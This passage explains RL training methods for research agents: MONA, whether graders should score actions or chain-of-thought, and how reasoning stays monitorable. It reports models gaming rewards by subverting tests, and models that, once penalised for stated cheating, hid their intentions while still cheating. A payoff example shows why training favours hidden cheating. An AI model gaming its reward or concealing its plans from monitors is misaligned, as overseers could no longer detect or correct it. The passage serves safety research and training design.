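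In each setting, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but behaved less as intended. The overseer didn't have to detect the trick, because MONA training no longer rewarded the first step for making the trick possible.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn from delayed success. Suppose a search for traffic on neighbouring roads looks irrelevant to the overseer but often leads to much better reports. With ordinary training, the agent would eventually learn to run that search. With MONA, it would not unless the overseer started approving of it. The agent's planning is therefore limited by the overseer's foresight, and how much this hurts performance depends on the task. The MONA experiments had either two steps or a very simple world, so they provide little evidence of how much it would hurt a research agent with 60 turns.

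MONA also doesn't protect against tricks within a single turn. If the overseer is an LLM judge that gives higher scores for opening press releases, the agent will still learn to open them. The developer can't fix this by adding the final score to every turn, because that would restore the link between early actions and late rewards. An outcome reward helps when the turn score is easier to exploit than the final score, and MONA helps in the opposite case. For research reports, a developer may have good reason to distrust both scores.

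### Scoring the action or scoring the reasoning

A turn usually includes reasoning text, known as a chain of thought, as well as an action. In it, an agent might write that a study measured background pollution, then decide to describe it as roadside pollution because the rubric asks for that. A judge that read this reasoning could penalise the turn.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of work by Baker and colleagues, explains why it is risky to penalise models for thoughts about cheating. Models trained by reinforcement learning often stated openly in their reasoning that they planned to cheat, for example by subverting the tests in a coding task, and another language model could detect this by reading the reasoning. When the researchers penalised such thoughts during training, the models hid their intentions and most of the cheating continued.

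Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for cheating and a penalty of 1 for admitting it in its reasoning. It gets 0 if it cheats openly or fails honestly, but 1 if it cheats without mentioning it. Training will favour hidden cheating unless the judge can also detect it from the action itself. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models.

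OpenAI repeated this position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its September 2026 guidelines on the evidence developers should produce before continuing a major training run. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and tuning the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

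The two recommendations are compatible if the grader judges actions. It can read the agent's tool calls, their results and the finished report, and penalise a quotation that doesn't match its source. A separate monitor can read the agent's reasoning without affecting the reward. If it finds the agent planning to add extra citations to raise its score, the developer can correct the grader's instructions. Extra citations then stop raising the reward, and the agent gets no direct reward for hiding its plans.

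Among turn-level methods, Dr.Credit and the method from Deng and colleagues don't need to grade private reasoning, while ArenaRL's judge reads it. Process reward models for mathematics usually score the written reasoning because it is the work they are meant to check.

Hiding an agent's reasoning from the grader reduces the training pressure on that reasoning but doesn't eliminate it, because GRPO still applies the advantage to the reasoning tokens even when the score depends only on the action. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. They treat this control as an imperfect indicator of how hard a model is to monitor, and expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

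The rule is also easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its investigation found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment from Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

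If a research agent's reasoning is withheld from the judge, the judge may have no explanation for an unusual search. The developer can require a short statement of purpose with each tool call and give the judge that instead. Training will then shape these statements to score well with the judge, so they can't serve as evidence of the agent's intentions. The private reasoning is better evidence, as OpenAI notes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), because a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.
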